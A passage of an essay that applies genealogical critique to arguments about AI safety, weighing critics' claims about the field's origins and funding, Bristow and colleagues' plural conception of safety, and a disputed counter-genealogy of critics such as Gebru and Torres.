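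Srinivasan thinks that much of the best genealogical writing works like this. On her reading, Nietzsche and Michel Foucault were less interested in whether our ideas are true than in what they do and whose power they support. One of her examples is the historian Samuel Moyn's work on human rights. Moyn argues that talk of human rights helped legitimise Western intervention in other countries, and that its focus on whether people have enough left room for inequality to grow. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that Moyn was confusing human rights with flawed attempts to put them into practice. Srinivasan thinks this misses the point, because Moyn was explaining why the idea became so successful and what powerful people were able to do with it.

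AI researchers have a similar argument about the word "safety". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that using the word only for extinction implies that a biased police algorithm is not a safety problem for the people it misidentifies. They also find "misalignment" a euphemism when a system has wrongly deprived someone of a job or a loan. They quote the linguist Emily Bender, who attributes such habits to an elite that worries about extinction because its members are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

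Safety researchers have answers, but they have to defend their priorities as well as their results. They can say that extinction would kill the poor and the marginalised along with everyone else, and that few other people were working on the risk when they started. They can also question whether the field's origins explain its omissions, since some companies with no roots in effective altruism also leave discrimination out of their safety frameworks.

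Critics need evidence for this version as well. Srinivasan acknowledges that an idea's effects can explain its success only if some mechanism connects the two, so showing that an idea is useful to powerful people is not enough. Either somebody promoted the idea because of what it would do, or something selected it, much as evolution selects useful traits. In AI safety, the mechanism could be money. If funders and companies mostly fund and hire people whose research does not threaten them, the questions that suit them will thrive even if nobody planned it. Someone could test this by comparing successful grant applications with rejected ones. Bender's suggestion is weaker, because it is a guess about motives and many people who are not rich also fear extinction.

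Bristow and her colleagues suggest a way to act on this criticism without abandoning the field. They borrow Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and the many conceptions of it. Almost everyone accepts the concept of AI safety. The belief that AGI is humanity's destiny belongs to one conception of it, which researchers can reject while developing a better one. Bristow and her colleagues add that a community with objectionable origins can still develop in valuable directions, or the reverse. This advice is sensible, but critics will fairly ask who gets to develop the new conception, since the people with the most money and staff still have the most influence.

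### A genealogy of the critics

Someone writing for effective altruists traced the critics' own views in the same way and gave them an acronym built from 23 labels, including "personalist", "therapeutic" and "localist". In this account, the critics' suspicion of progress began with Catholic and royalist Anglican polemics against Calvinism. Romantic reactionaries took it up in the nineteenth century, as did literary movements that disliked both capitalism and socialism in the twentieth. It moved from the political right to the left after the Second World War and the upheavals of 1968, and reached its present form in the environmental and anti-globalisation campaigns of the 1990s. The writer believes this suspicion underlies nearly every left-wing objection to effective altruism and AI safety.

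Some readers asked whether this was satire. The author meant it seriously, but had not yet given sources for the history and promised to add them. So far the history fails the most basic condition, because nothing connects a seventeenth-century Anglican to Timnit Gebru in the way that the Extropians' mailing list connects Max More to Yudkowsky. One reader doubted that secular critics were taking sides in an old theological quarrel. The author then narrowed the claim to vocal critics such as Gebru and Torres, who in the author's view attack the whole idea of progress. The author said these critics were mostly drawing on religious thought, perhaps without knowing it. A reader replied that Gebru and Torres do not oppose technology or progress in general.

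The author's suggestion of unconscious influence is close to Gebru and Torres's concession that people working on AGI may not know how near they are to the TESCREAL worldviews. In both cases, a belief can belong to the bundle even if its holder has never heard of its supposed source. If this is unfair to Gebru, it is also unfair to a safety engineer who has never read Huxley. Critics who call the TESCREAL argument a genetic fallacy therefore cannot use the Anglicans to dismiss Gebru.

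If better evidence turned up, the critics' history would matter in the same limited way as the history of AI safety. Readers could reasonably ask whether an inherited distrust of utopias leads Torres to give too little weight to the people new technology might save. But they would have no reason to doubt that face recognition has led to false accusations, because court records and error rates can show this regardless of what Torres thinks about progress.
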